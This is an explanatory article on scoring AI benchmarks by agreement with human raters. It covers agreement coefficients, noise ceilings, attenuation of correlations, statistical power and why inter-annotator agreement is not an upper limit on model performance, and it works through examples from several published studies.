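# Statistical power and noise ceilings in benchmarks scored by agreement with human raters

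## What does it mean to score a model by agreement with human raters?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks have undisputed answers, such as the value of a sum or whether a program passes its tests. Others depend on judgment, such as whether a chatbot's reply is harmful or which of two answers serves a user better. The people who build these benchmarks pay human raters and use their judgments as the answer key. A model scores higher the more closely its outputs match those judgments.

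An item is one thing to judge, such as a conversation or a pair of answers, and a rater is a person who judges items. N is the number of items, K is the number of ratings per item, and R is the number of different raters in the whole study. K is usually small; *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) puts it at one to five. The raters stand in for a larger group, the rater population, whose judgment the benchmark should represent, such as all adult users of a chatbot or all trained moderators at a company.

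### From ratings to a score

The simplest method reduces each item's ratings to one label. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used it to build a test set for tools that screen chatbot conversations. Three raters judged each of 1,725 pairs of a prompt and a reply on whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. An answer shared by at least two raters became the correct label. Items could lack such an answer because raters were allowed to choose "unsure", and those items were dropped. The simplest score on such a set is accuracy, the share of items on which the tool's answer matches the label. *WildGuard* reports a related score, F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the tool flags.

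A majority label doesn't show the size of the majority, so a two-to-one split counts the same as a unanimous verdict. The term also has two easily confused meanings. It can mean the label that most of the three hired raters chose, or the label that most of the rater population would choose, which nobody observes directly. Most of the problems with small panels arise because these two labels can differ.

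When raters give numbers instead of categories, benchmark builders often average the numbers and check whether the model ranks the items in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In a 2026 task at SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, at least five people rated from 1 to 5 how plausible one sense of an ambiguous word was in a short story, and entrants had to predict the average rating. The system in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reached a correlation of 0.731. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how well a perfect entrant could have done.

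*FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, also uses rank correlation to evaluate automated judges, comparing the average safety score from three AI models with the average human score for each image. It adds the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two scores. This is a sensible addition because a judge that scored every image exactly one point too high would still have a perfect rank correlation.

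Another approach is to show people two replies and ask which is better. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected 16,038 such comparisons from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the replies of two anonymous models. They used the votes to test reward models, which score replies to guide the training of other models. A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which it gives the higher score to the reply the person preferred. Only one person voted on each comparison, so K is 1. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also uses the set in its evaluations.

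Some reward model benchmarks measure correctness rather than agreement with human raters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction and classes itself as a correctness benchmark, partly because preferences are subjective. Its 450 safety items rely on written rubrics for when a model should comply, which the builders checked by hand. The distinction is blurry in practice because writing a rubric also takes human judgment.

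The most demanding kind of score keeps all the ratings. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which a system must predict how raters' answers divide on tasks covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the response is "hi". Four people rated the sarcasm of that response from 1 to 6, and gave 1, 3, 1 and 2. The target is therefore one half on 1, a quarter on 2 and a quarter on 3.

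The score is the distance between the predicted division of ratings and the real one. Manhattan distance adds up the differences category by category, while Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. Suppose one system puts everything on 1, while another puts half on 1 and half on 6. Both are at a Manhattan distance of 1.0 from the target, but their Wasserstein distances are 0.75 and 1.75, which fits the intuition that predicting 6 ("extremely sarcastic") is the worse mistake. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore use Wasserstein distance where the answers form a scale. This scoring requires disaggregated ratings, meaning that every individual rating is released with an anonymous identifier for the rater, instead of one combined label per item.

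### Measuring how far raters agree

Disagreement among the raters affects all of these scores, so builders usually report how much the raters disagree. The obvious measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give a hypothetical example in which obstetricians A and C classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate.

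| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 17 of 20, or 85%. But two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A labels 30% of the recordings "abnormal" and C labels 45% of them "abnormal". By chance they would agree on "abnormal" for 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of recordings and on "normal" for 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, so pₑ = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

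The correction lowers the score most when one label is rare, as "unsafe" often is. Suppose two raters read 200 conversations, each call 20 of them unsafe, and agree on 170, which is 85% again. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.17. The low figure is fair because the raters agree on only 5 unsafe conversations, and their other 165 agreements are on conversations both called safe. *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, shows a similar but less extreme gap. Its raters agreed on the harmful-or-safe label for 382 of 525 pairs, close to 73%, yet the average kappa was only 0.31.

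Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more. Rao and colleagues report Fleiss's kappas of 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful replies, so their raters found refusals much easier to recognise than harm.

Krippendorff's alpha is even more flexible, because it allows items to have different numbers of ratings and can count a 1 against a 4 as a larger disagreement than a 1 against a 2. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that alpha indicates reliability only if the raters work independently from the same instructions, if they are interchangeable, and if nobody knows the correct answers. A model is not interchangeable with the people whose ratings are used to score it. Agreement coefficients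 also don't detect errors that all the raters share, so raters who all misread the instructions in the same way will still show high agreement.

For numerical ratings the standard tool is the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a simple model in which each rating is the sum of an overall average, the item's true deviation from that average, and noise. The coefficient is the variance of the true deviations divided by the total variance:

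ICC = σ²(items) / (σ²(items) + σ²(noise))

The reliability of ratings is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between items rather than rater noise. Averaging several ratings cancels some of the noise, so a panel's average is more reliable than a single rater's score. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three evaluators rated AI answers to patients' questions. For patient safety, the intraclass correlation, an estimate of reliability, was 0.246 for a single evaluator and 0.494 for the average of all three. About half the variance in the averaged ratings was therefore noise, and the paper calls its comparisons between models on that measure provisional.

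Some raters are also harsher than others. In *DisaBench*, the median harm rating for prompts ranged from 2 to 4 across four raters, although they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both an "absolute agreement" version of the coefficient, which counts differences in harshness as error, and a "consistency" version, which ignores them. A benchmark scored by rank correlation needs little more than consistency from its raters, but one that sorts items into safe and unsafe at a fixed threshold also needs them to agree on the absolute level of harm.

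### Why raters disagree

None of these coefficients reveals why two people gave different answers, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Raters sometimes misread the instructions or click the wrong button. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses the word "error" for labels given for invalid reasons like these, but not for differing labels that are all valid. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a study in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency is presumably wavering on close calls rather than carelessness. More ratings will average out either kind to the extent that it is random.

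Ambiguity affects even careful raters. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes unclear tasks from unclear items. A task is unclear if, for example, the guidelines do not say whether "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" is a place or an organisation. Each rater then has to guess, and a better guideline solves the problem. An item such as a message containing a reclaimed slur can stay unclear under any guideline, since whether it is hateful depends on who wrote it. In safety data, *CourtGuard* (2026), which audits labels from the *WildGuard* test set, points to replies that open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content anyway. Separate questions about refusal and harm can capture both facts, which a single safe-or-unsafe verdict cannot do.

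Finally, people hold lasting differences of opinion. The best evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. GPT-4.1 was given ratings of 100 prompts as examples and had to predict each person's ratings of the other 50. Its error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.254 when the examples were average ratings, and fell to 0.196 when they were the person's own. If the differences between people were only slips, using their own ratings would not have helped. Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% once the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Most of the variance lay between prompts, which limits what traits could explain, but a person's past ratings still seem to be a much better guide to their judgments than the groups they belong to.

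Telling these causes apart takes extra work, such as having raters explain their labels and then judging whether each explanation is sound, as was done for one of the LeWiDi datasets. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) analysed apparent disagreements over what toxic meanings Reddit comments implied and found that many reflected defensible readings rather than noise.

Researchers disagree about how to handle differences of opinion among raters. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends better instructions for subjectivity as well as for ambiguity. This works if the aim is to apply one policy consistently, but if the benchmark is meant to represent what a population thinks, instructions that remove those differences also remove part of what it is meant to measure.

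### Ceilings and power

Disagreement causes two problems, and curing one may do nothing for the other.

Scoring by agreement with human raters limits both how high a model can score and which differences between models it can detect. The noise ceiling is the highest expected score that a perfect model could reach against a given set of human ratings. It is below a perfect score because the ratings contain random variation that no model could predict. The true difference between two models may also be smaller than the variation in their scores from one sample of items and raters to the next.

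The Chatbot Arena data has more than 16,000 votes, enough to measure a reward model's accuracy quite precisely and detect fairly small gaps between models. But each comparison has only one vote, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not raise the ceiling. *PluriHarms* has the opposite problem. The average of 100 ratings is a stable target, so a score against that average would have a ceiling close to perfect, but with only 50 prompts held out for testing, it is hard to separate two good models.

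A p-value helps in judging whether a gap between two models' scores is real. It is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. Readers often mistake it for the probability that the models are equally good. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. When power is low, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the models are equal, because the benchmark may be too small to detect a difference. The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true difference that a benchmark can detect at a given power.

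The bootstrap estimates how much a benchmark result might have differed with another draw of items. From a benchmark of N items, it draws N at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the results as the estimate. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, for instance, resampled 132 chatbot answers to dental questions 5,000 times, keeping each answer's three ratings together, to put a range around its intraclass correlations.

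### A running example

As an illustration, an invented benchmark has N conversations between users and a chatbot, and raters label each one safe or unsafe. Most of the rater population would choose the same label for a given conversation, and a randomly drawn rater gives that majority label with probability q = 0.8, the single-rater accuracy. In the simplest version, q is the same for every conversation and raters depart from the majority independently.

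In this example, model A matches the population's majority label on 82% of conversations and model B matches it on 80%. These are the models' true accuracies, which no one running the benchmark can see. The leaderboard shows observed accuracy, which is how often each model matches the labels that the K raters for each conversation happened to give.

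## How does disagreement among raters cap the score a model can reach?

A perfect model for the safe/unsafe task would always give the label that most of the rater population would choose, but it would still score below 100%. With one rater per conversation and a probability q = 0.8 that the rater gives the majority label, its expected score is 80%, because it is marked wrong the 20% of the time that the rater gives the minority label. A model that cannot know which rater will label a conversation cannot do better than giving the more common label every time.

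### Accuracy against a panel

Benchmarks that collect several ratings per item usually score models against the majority of the panel. M_K(q) is the probability that the majority of K raters matches the majority of the rater population, when each rater does so independently with probability q. A panel of three succeeds if all three raters match the population, or if exactly two of them do, which can happen in three ways:

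M₃(q) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

For q = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. For any odd K, the general formula adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half the raters match the population:

M_K(q) = Σ C(K, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than K/2

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j raters out of K. An even panel can tie, and if a coin toss settles the ties, a fourth rater adds nothing to a panel of three.

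A perfect model always gives the population's label, so M_K(q) is also its expected accuracy, and therefore the noise ceiling. The middle column below shows how the ceiling rises with K when every conversation has q = 0.8. The right-hand column shows the ceiling for a benchmark with the same average q, where 70% of the conversations are fairly clear (q = 0.9) and 30% are contested (q = 0.567).

| Raters per item (K) | Ceiling, all items at q = 0.8 | Ceiling, mixed items |
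|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.860 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.881 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.903 |

Five raters find the population's majority 99.1% of the time on a clear conversation but only 62% of the time on a contested one. The average across the mix is 0.881, and even eleven raters leave the ceiling near 0.90. Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don't Label Twice* that an uneven mix never has a higher ceiling than a uniform one with the same average q. Above one half, M_K(q), the chance that K raters find the majority, flattens as q rises, so easy items raise the ceiling less than hard items lower it. In the extreme case, raters are unanimous on 60% of the items and evenly split on the rest. The average q is again 0.8, and the ceiling stays at 0.8 however many raters vote.

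The average q is therefore enough to find the ceiling against single ratings, but finding the ceiling against panels also requires knowing how q varies between items.

The ceiling also depends on the measure. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations are unsafe by the population's verdict, with one rating each and q = 0.8 throughout. A perfect model flags exactly those 100. The raters call 80 of them unsafe, along with 180 of the 900 safe conversations. F1 is twice the number of items that both the model and the raters call unsafe, divided by the total number of "unsafe" verdicts from both. The model's F1 is therefore 160/360, or 0.44, although its accuracy on the same labels is 80%. Five raters per item would raise its F1 to 0.76. A low F1 on a rare harm may thus be due to the labels as much as the model.

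Scores that compare the predicted split of ratings with the actual split, such as those in the LeWiDi competition, have a floor on the error instead of a cap on the score. If the population is evenly split between two answers and four people rate the item, a model that correctly predicts an even split will still have an average error of 0.375 in Manhattan distance.

### What label noise does to a gap

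An imperfect model can match a rater in two ways. Both may give the population's label, or both may depart from it, which on a two-label task means that they agree with each other. If a is the model's true accuracy, and its errors are independent of the rater's, then

observed accuracy = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

For model A this is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.692, and for model B it is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.680. The leaderboard would on average show 69.2% and 68.0%, so a true gap of 2 points has become 1.2. Subtracting one model's formula from the other's shows why:

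observed gap = (2q − 1) × true gap

The factor is 0.6 at q = 0.8 and 0 at q = 0.5, where the labels are random and the gap disappears. For a panel of K raters, M_K(q) replaces q. At q = 0.8, the expected scores are 75.3% and 73.8% with three raters, 78.3% and 76.5% with five, and 81.3% and 79.3% with eleven, which restores almost the full gap.

These calculations assume that label errors are independent of model errors, but in practice some conversations are hard for both raters and models. If a model does better on the conversations where raters agree more, its observed accuracy exceeds the formula's prediction by twice the covariance between q and a across items. For example, if model A is right on 90% of the clear conversations and 63% of the contested ones in the table's mixed benchmark, its true accuracy is still 82%, but it scores 72.9% against single raters instead of 69.2%. Inverting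 the formula would then give an estimated true accuracy of 88%.

Dependence can also reverse a ranking. Only the conversations on which the two models disagree affect the gap between them. Suppose A alone is right on 10% of the conversations and B alone is right on 8%. Dorner and Hardt use separate label accuracies for these two groups, q_A and q_B, and the expected gap is then

observed gap = (2q_A − 1) × 10 points − (2q_B − 1) × 8 points

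When q_A and q_B are both 0.8, the gap is 1.2 points, as before. But if A's extra successes are on more contested conversations, with q_A = 0.75 and q_B = 0.85, the gap becomes 5.0 − 5.6 = −0.6 points, and B, the worse model, scores higher. A larger sample only makes this wrong ranking more certain. More raters help in this case, because panels of five raise the label accuracies to 0.90 and 0.97 and put A back ahead by about 0.4 points.

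Dorner and Hardt consider such reversals unusual, since the better model's mistakes will often be on the harder items, which has the opposite effect. In their example of a reversal, the worse model trained on part of the test set and learned its label errors. A safety classifier trained on other labels from the same raters could gain a smaller advantage if it learned their labeling habits.

### The ceiling for correlation

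For averaged numerical ratings, let T be the average rating that the whole rater population would give an item. A panel's average is then Y = T + noise, and a perfect model predicts T. The correlation between the two is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The noise is unrelated to T, so the covariance is just the variance of T:

r(T, Y) = σ²(T) / (σ(T) × σ(Y)) = σ(T) / σ(Y) = √reliability

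The last step follows because reliability is σ²(T) / σ²(Y). When the averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect model can expect a correlation of 0.71. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the general rule, known as attenuation, which covers imperfect models as well:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The rule is exact for Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, but approximate for the rank correlations that many benchmarks report.

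Uto (2026) checked the ceiling by simulation in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* Two artificial raters marked 1,000 essays from 0 to 10 with random error, and an ideal model gave each essay its true mark. With an error of about one mark, the ideal model's correlation with the raters' average was 0.967, and the ceiling estimated from the raters' marks alone was 0.972. With an error of about three marks, the figures were 0.802 and 0.806.

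Averaging K independent ratings divides the noise variance by K. If ρ₁ is the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of the average follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁)

For the safety ratings in the lumbar fusion study, the formula correctly predicts the reliability of three evaluators from that of one, and the ceiling is 0.70. *SCRIBE* (2026) compares models with human judgments of meaning and uses more raters. Its single ratings have reliabilities between 0.245 and 0.400, but averages of eight ratings have reliabilities between 0.72 and 0.84, which puts the ceilings between 0.85 and 0.92. Averaging enough unreliable ratings can therefore produce a usable target.

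### A worked case: how safe a street feels

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts from photographs how safe a street feels, tested in Huddersfield in northern England. Volunteers gave 494 street images 3,669 ratings from 1 to 5, an average of 7.4 per image. Two people rating the same image differed by 1.17 points on average. The system's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.262.

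To estimate the ceiling, the researchers randomly split each image's raters into two halves, averaged the ratings within each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. The mean correlation over 2,000 splits was 0.356. This is the reliability of half a panel, so they used the Spearman–Brown formula with K = 2 to calculate the reliability of the full panel, which is 2 × 0.356 / 1.356 = 0.525.

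They report a single-rating reliability of 0.138 and a ceiling of 0.737. The reported figures are slightly inconsistent. The square root of 0.525 is 0.725, whereas a single-rating reliability of 0.138, with 7.4 ratings per image, gives a mean-rating reliability of 0.54 and a ceiling of 0.736. The discrepancy barely affects the conclusion, since the system reaches about 36% of the ceiling either way.

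The single-rating reliability of 0.138 is less secure, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that every image had the same number of ratings, but 16 images had about 64 each and the other 478 had around five. If every image had five ratings, a panel reliability of 0.525 would imply a single-rating reliability of 0.18. If 0.138 is correct, the ceiling would be 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

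Attenuation also explains why the same predictions had a correlation of only 0.125 with individual ratings, which are much noisier than averages. Dividing the correlation with averaged ratings, 0.262, by its ceiling of 0.737 gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.36. Multiplying that by the single-rating ceiling of 0.37 gives an expected correlation of 0.13.

Most of the system's shortfall is not due to rater noise, since even unlimited raters would raise its correlation only to about 0.36. Parkinson and colleagues also tested a second system, which had done 44% better on their development benchmark but reached 0.250 in the field, statistically indistinguishable from the first. They suggest that some shared external constraint limited both systems. The noise ceiling is unlikely to be that constraint, because both scores were only about a third of it. A likelier one, which they also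 discuss, is that both systems learned from the same 49 images, taken in another country with a different camera set-up.

### Estimating a ceiling from real ratings

Benchmark builders can't observe q or T directly, so they have to estimate the ceiling from how much their raters disagree, which requires at least two ratings on some items. In the Chatbot Arena data, only one visitor votes on each comparison, so the votes don't directly show how often a second visitor would have made the same choice. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels for each item in a small sample when designing a benchmark, even if most items will get only one.

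For averaged ratings, the intraclass correlation estimates the same reliability as the split-half method, without random splitting. Its standard form assumes that every item has the same number of ratings. Items in *SCRIBE* had between 8 and 20, so *SCRIBE* drew eight ratings per item at random, repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the results. It also shuffled the ratings across items, which destroys any real signal. The reliability of the eight-rating averages was below 0.13 in at least 95% of the shuffles.

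The leave-one-rater-out method estimates something else. It correlates each rater's scores with the average of all the other raters, and then takes the mean over raters. Both sides of that comparison contain noise, so under the same simple model the expected result is

√(ρ₁ × ρ_K₋₁)

With five raters and a single-rating reliability of 0.3, the expected leave-one-out correlation, between one rater and the mean of the other four, is 0.44. The ceiling for a perfect model, the square root of the intraclass correlation for the five-rater mean, is 0.83. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report both quantities for ratings of how strongly people associate phrases such as "a chiseled jawline" with each gender. They interpret the first as the performance of a typical rater and the second as the limit for an ideal model.

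Mistaking a typical rater's agreement with the other raters for the ceiling can make a model seem to have no room left to improve. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images, and each person's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. An automated judge reached 0.698 against the average of all four. The paper discusses these results as a "human ceiling", but if the raters' errors are independent and similar in size, leave-one-out correlations of around 0.62 imply a single-rating reliability of about 0.51 and a true ceiling near 0.90. The judge had matched a typical rater but could still improve considerably. Agreement between two individual raters is lower still, and papers often mistake that for a ceiling too.

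Some studies score a model against each person separately and then average the scores. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, where twelve people judged each set of images by ranking pairs of faces by how different they looked. To get an upper bound, the researchers averaged all twelve people's rankings and measured how well that average predicted each person. This bound is slightly too high because the average includes the person's own answers, along with their errors. For the lower bound, the researchers left that person out of the average. The result is slightly too low because an average of eleven people is still a noisy estimate of what the population thinks. The expected score of a perfect model lies between the two bounds, which get closer as the number of raters grows.

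Categorical labels bring a different bias. The best guess for an item is its most common label in the population, so the ceiling against a single random rater is the largest label probability, averaged over items. The obvious estimate uses the largest share among the ratings collected, but with few raters this is too high. If the population is evenly split between two labels on every item, the true ceiling is 0.5. But three raters always produce a majority of at least two to one, and the largest share averages 0.75. With five raters it averages 0.69.

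*TASTE* (2026) is a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, with five designers voting on each pair. The paper gives a ceiling of 0.741, which is the average share of votes for the winning side. It describes this as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but the formula also counts the rater's own vote. Coin tosses alone would give 0.69, so the figure is weak evidence of shared taste. A model predicting the panel's majority can also exceed 0.741, as *TASTE* notes. The paper offers a second ceiling, which assumes perfect predictions for 5–0 and 4–1 votes and coin-toss accuracy for 3–2 votes. This second ceiling is only a rough guide. If 70% of the population prefers one design, a perfect model will match the winner of a 3–2 vote 70% of the time and the winner of a 4–1 vote 93% of the time.

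The most careful treatment of this bias is by Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*. It starts from entropy, a measure in bits of how evenly an item's labels are spread, and applies Fano's inequality to each item:

H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(C − 1)

Fano's inequality is H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(C − 1), where H is the entropy of the item's labels across the population, C is the number of possible labels, e is the error rate of any predictor on that item, and h(e) is the entropy of a two-way split between e and 1 − e. The smallest e that satisfies it is a lower limit on the error. With two labels split 80/20, H is 0.72 bits and the limit is 0.2, which is the true minimum error. With three labels split 60/40/0, H is 0.97 bits and the limit is about 0.22, although the best guess is wrong 40% of the time. Fano's bound can therefore put the ceiling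 too high when there are more than two labels. Inoshita uses the exact minimum error, 1 minus the largest label probability, as the main limit and reports Fano's bound beside it.

Either calculation needs the population's label probabilities, and small panels provide little information about them. Inoshita examined GoEmotions, a collection of comments labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each, and merged the emotions into seven classes. The lowest achievable error was 0.258 when calculated from the raw label shares and 0.391 with an estimator designed for small samples. The classifier had an error rate of 0.388, so a third of its errors were avoidable according to the first estimate, but its error was already below the achievable minimum according to the second.

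Careless labelling also causes part of the disagreement, and correcting for it lowered the first estimate to 0.197. Across all combinations of methods, the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. Inoshita firmly claims only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable. A ceiling quoted to three decimal places is misleadingly precise for a benchmark with three raters per item.

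### Scores above the ceiling, and scores divided by it

A noise ceiling is an expected score, so a model can exceed it by luck. On 500 conversations with one rating each and q = 0.8, a perfect model's score has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. It would score above 80% about half the time and above 83% about one time in twenty. The estimated ceiling also has sampling error. On a leaderboard with many models close to the ceiling, a few are likely to score above it.

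If a model scores above the ceiling by more than chance can explain, there must be another explanation. The ceiling estimate may be too low, as with leave-one-rater-out figures, or the model may have seen the test labels in training. The score and the ceiling may also measure agreement with different targets, such as the panel's majority and a single rater. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning sign and rules out interpreting it as superhuman performance. That study estimates the ceiling from half of each item's raters and scores the model against the other half, so that the same noise doesn't affect both.

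Many papers divide a model's score by the ceiling and report the result as a percentage. For correlations, this percentage estimates the correlation the model would have with perfectly reliable ratings. Dividing by the ceiling is useful for comparing results from benchmarks with different numbers of raters. Parkinson and colleagues recommend it for that purpose and also publish the uncorrected correlation.

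A model's percentage of the human ceiling is accurate only if the ceiling is calculated correctly. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, compared AI models with human ratings of the emotions that images evoke. On one set of images, their best model overall had a correlation of 0.39 with ratings of arousal (how stirred up an image makes people feel). They divided this by 0.69, the split-half agreement among the raters, to get 56% of the human ceiling. That percentage is too high, because 0.69 is a reliability and the ceiling is the square root of the full panel's reliability. If 0.69 is the raw correlation between two halves, the ceiling is 0.90 and the model reached 43% of it. If it already includes the Spearman–Brown correction, the ceiling is 0.83 and the model reached 47%.

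Accuracy should not be divided by its ceiling at all if the aim is to recover true accuracy. In the running example, 69.2% and 68.0% divided by 80% come to 86.5% and 85.0%, when the true accuracies are 82% and 80%. A model that guessed at random would score 50% and appear to reach 62.5% of the ceiling. The right correction subtracts the matches that come from shared departures before rescaling:

a = (observed accuracy − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

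This recovers 82% and 80% exactly if q is known and the errors are independent. Neither correction makes two models easier to tell apart, because each enlarges the noise in their scores by the same factor as the gap between them.

Shared mistakes are harder to deal with because every method here counts whatever the raters have in common as signal. Uto warns that when raters are biased in the same direction, averaging does not remove the error, and a model that predicts the true scores has a lower ceiling than estimated. If all the raters misread a safety guideline and mark harmless medical questions as unsafe, a model that copies the mistake can reach the estimated ceiling, but one that applies the guideline correctly cannot.

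## Can a model agree with raters more than they agree with one another?

A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with one another, although researchers have often assumed that it can't. In the running example, two raters each give the population's majority label with probability 0.8. They agree when both give it or both depart from it, which happens on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of conversations. A perfect model always gives the majority label, so it agrees with either rater on 80%. Model A is far from perfect but still agrees with a rater on 69.2%.

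Noise from both raters lowers their agreement with each other, while only the rater's noise lowers agreement between a rater and a perfect model. Model B matches a rater on 68% of conversations, the same rate as two raters, because its true accuracy of 80% equals a rater's. In this simple setting, a model exceeds human agreement once it is better than a single rater at finding the population's majority label. A model at that threshold can still gain 20 points of true accuracy.

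The old assumption holds in one case, when every item is either unanimous or evenly split. On evenly split items, a perfect model and a second rater each match a given rater half the time. In the earlier example of 60% unanimous and 40% evenly split items, both therefore agree with that rater on 60% + 20% = 80% of items. Real benchmarks also contain unevenly split items, on which a perfect model matches a single rater more often than a second rater does, so agreement between two raters is a lower bound on the ceiling against a single rater.

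*TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for AI travel planning, shows how wide the range of possible ceilings can be. Pairs of people agreed on 71.7% of its three-way judgments. The paper assumes that raters are equally reliable on every item, and calculates that a typical rater gives the right answer 83.9% of the time. Under that assumption, 83.9% would also be the ceiling on a model's agreement with one rater. If every item were either unanimous or evenly split, the ceiling would be 71.7%. The model agreed with people on 60.3% of judgments, which is below both ceilings. The paper converts this to a true accuracy of 68.9% and reports that the model reached 82% of the human ceiling. But true accuracy can go up to 100%, so the 82% compares the model's accuracy with a typical rater's.

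### The history of a false ceiling

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the assumption in language processing research that agreement between human annotators sets an upper limit on machine performance. They collected statements of it from six papers, some by leading researchers, and none of the six cited a source. A literature search service didn't find one either, but it found six papers describing 20 systems that scored above the agreement between human annotators. For those systems, the median human agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.836. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and identifying heart attacks from health records.

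Some of this evidence is rough, although one sound counterexample is enough to disprove a claimed upper limit. Most of the papers scored systems by F1, which is comparable with kappa only when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text. One paper was about detecting deception in real trials, where the right answer doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the results were not just noise, because scores and human agreement had a correlation of 0.81 across the 20 systems. That argument is weak, because selecting only the pairs in which one number exceeds the other makes even unrelated numbers correlate.

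Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided these complications by simulating the raters and the model. Each item had one random feature, and the chance that a rater labelled the item positive rose smoothly with the feature's value. Two raters followed this rule but drew their answers independently. Each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. Both raters then labelled the same 100 test items.

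Over 100 repetitions, the raters' average F1 against each other was 0.58, while the model's average F1 against them was 0.67. Average kappa was 0.16 between raters and about 0.35 between the model and a rater. The model did better because it always chose the likelier label, whereas the raters sometimes chose the other one. Under the rule these raters followed, about 0.35 is the highest expected kappa for any model against one of them. The model had therefore reached the real ceiling, which was roughly twice the supposed ceiling of 0.16.

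A second experiment made the task harder. The raters could have different thresholds for a positive label, answer with varying consistency, and use a second feature hidden from the model. In half of the conditions the model also answered with some randomness. Its average F1 was higher than the raters' in 46 of the 54 combinations. All eight exceptions involved the hidden feature, and in seven of them the model was also answering randomly. Differences between the raters' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other. The model also scored higher than the raters in the combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between the raters, slightly different thresholds and a hidden feature of modest importance.

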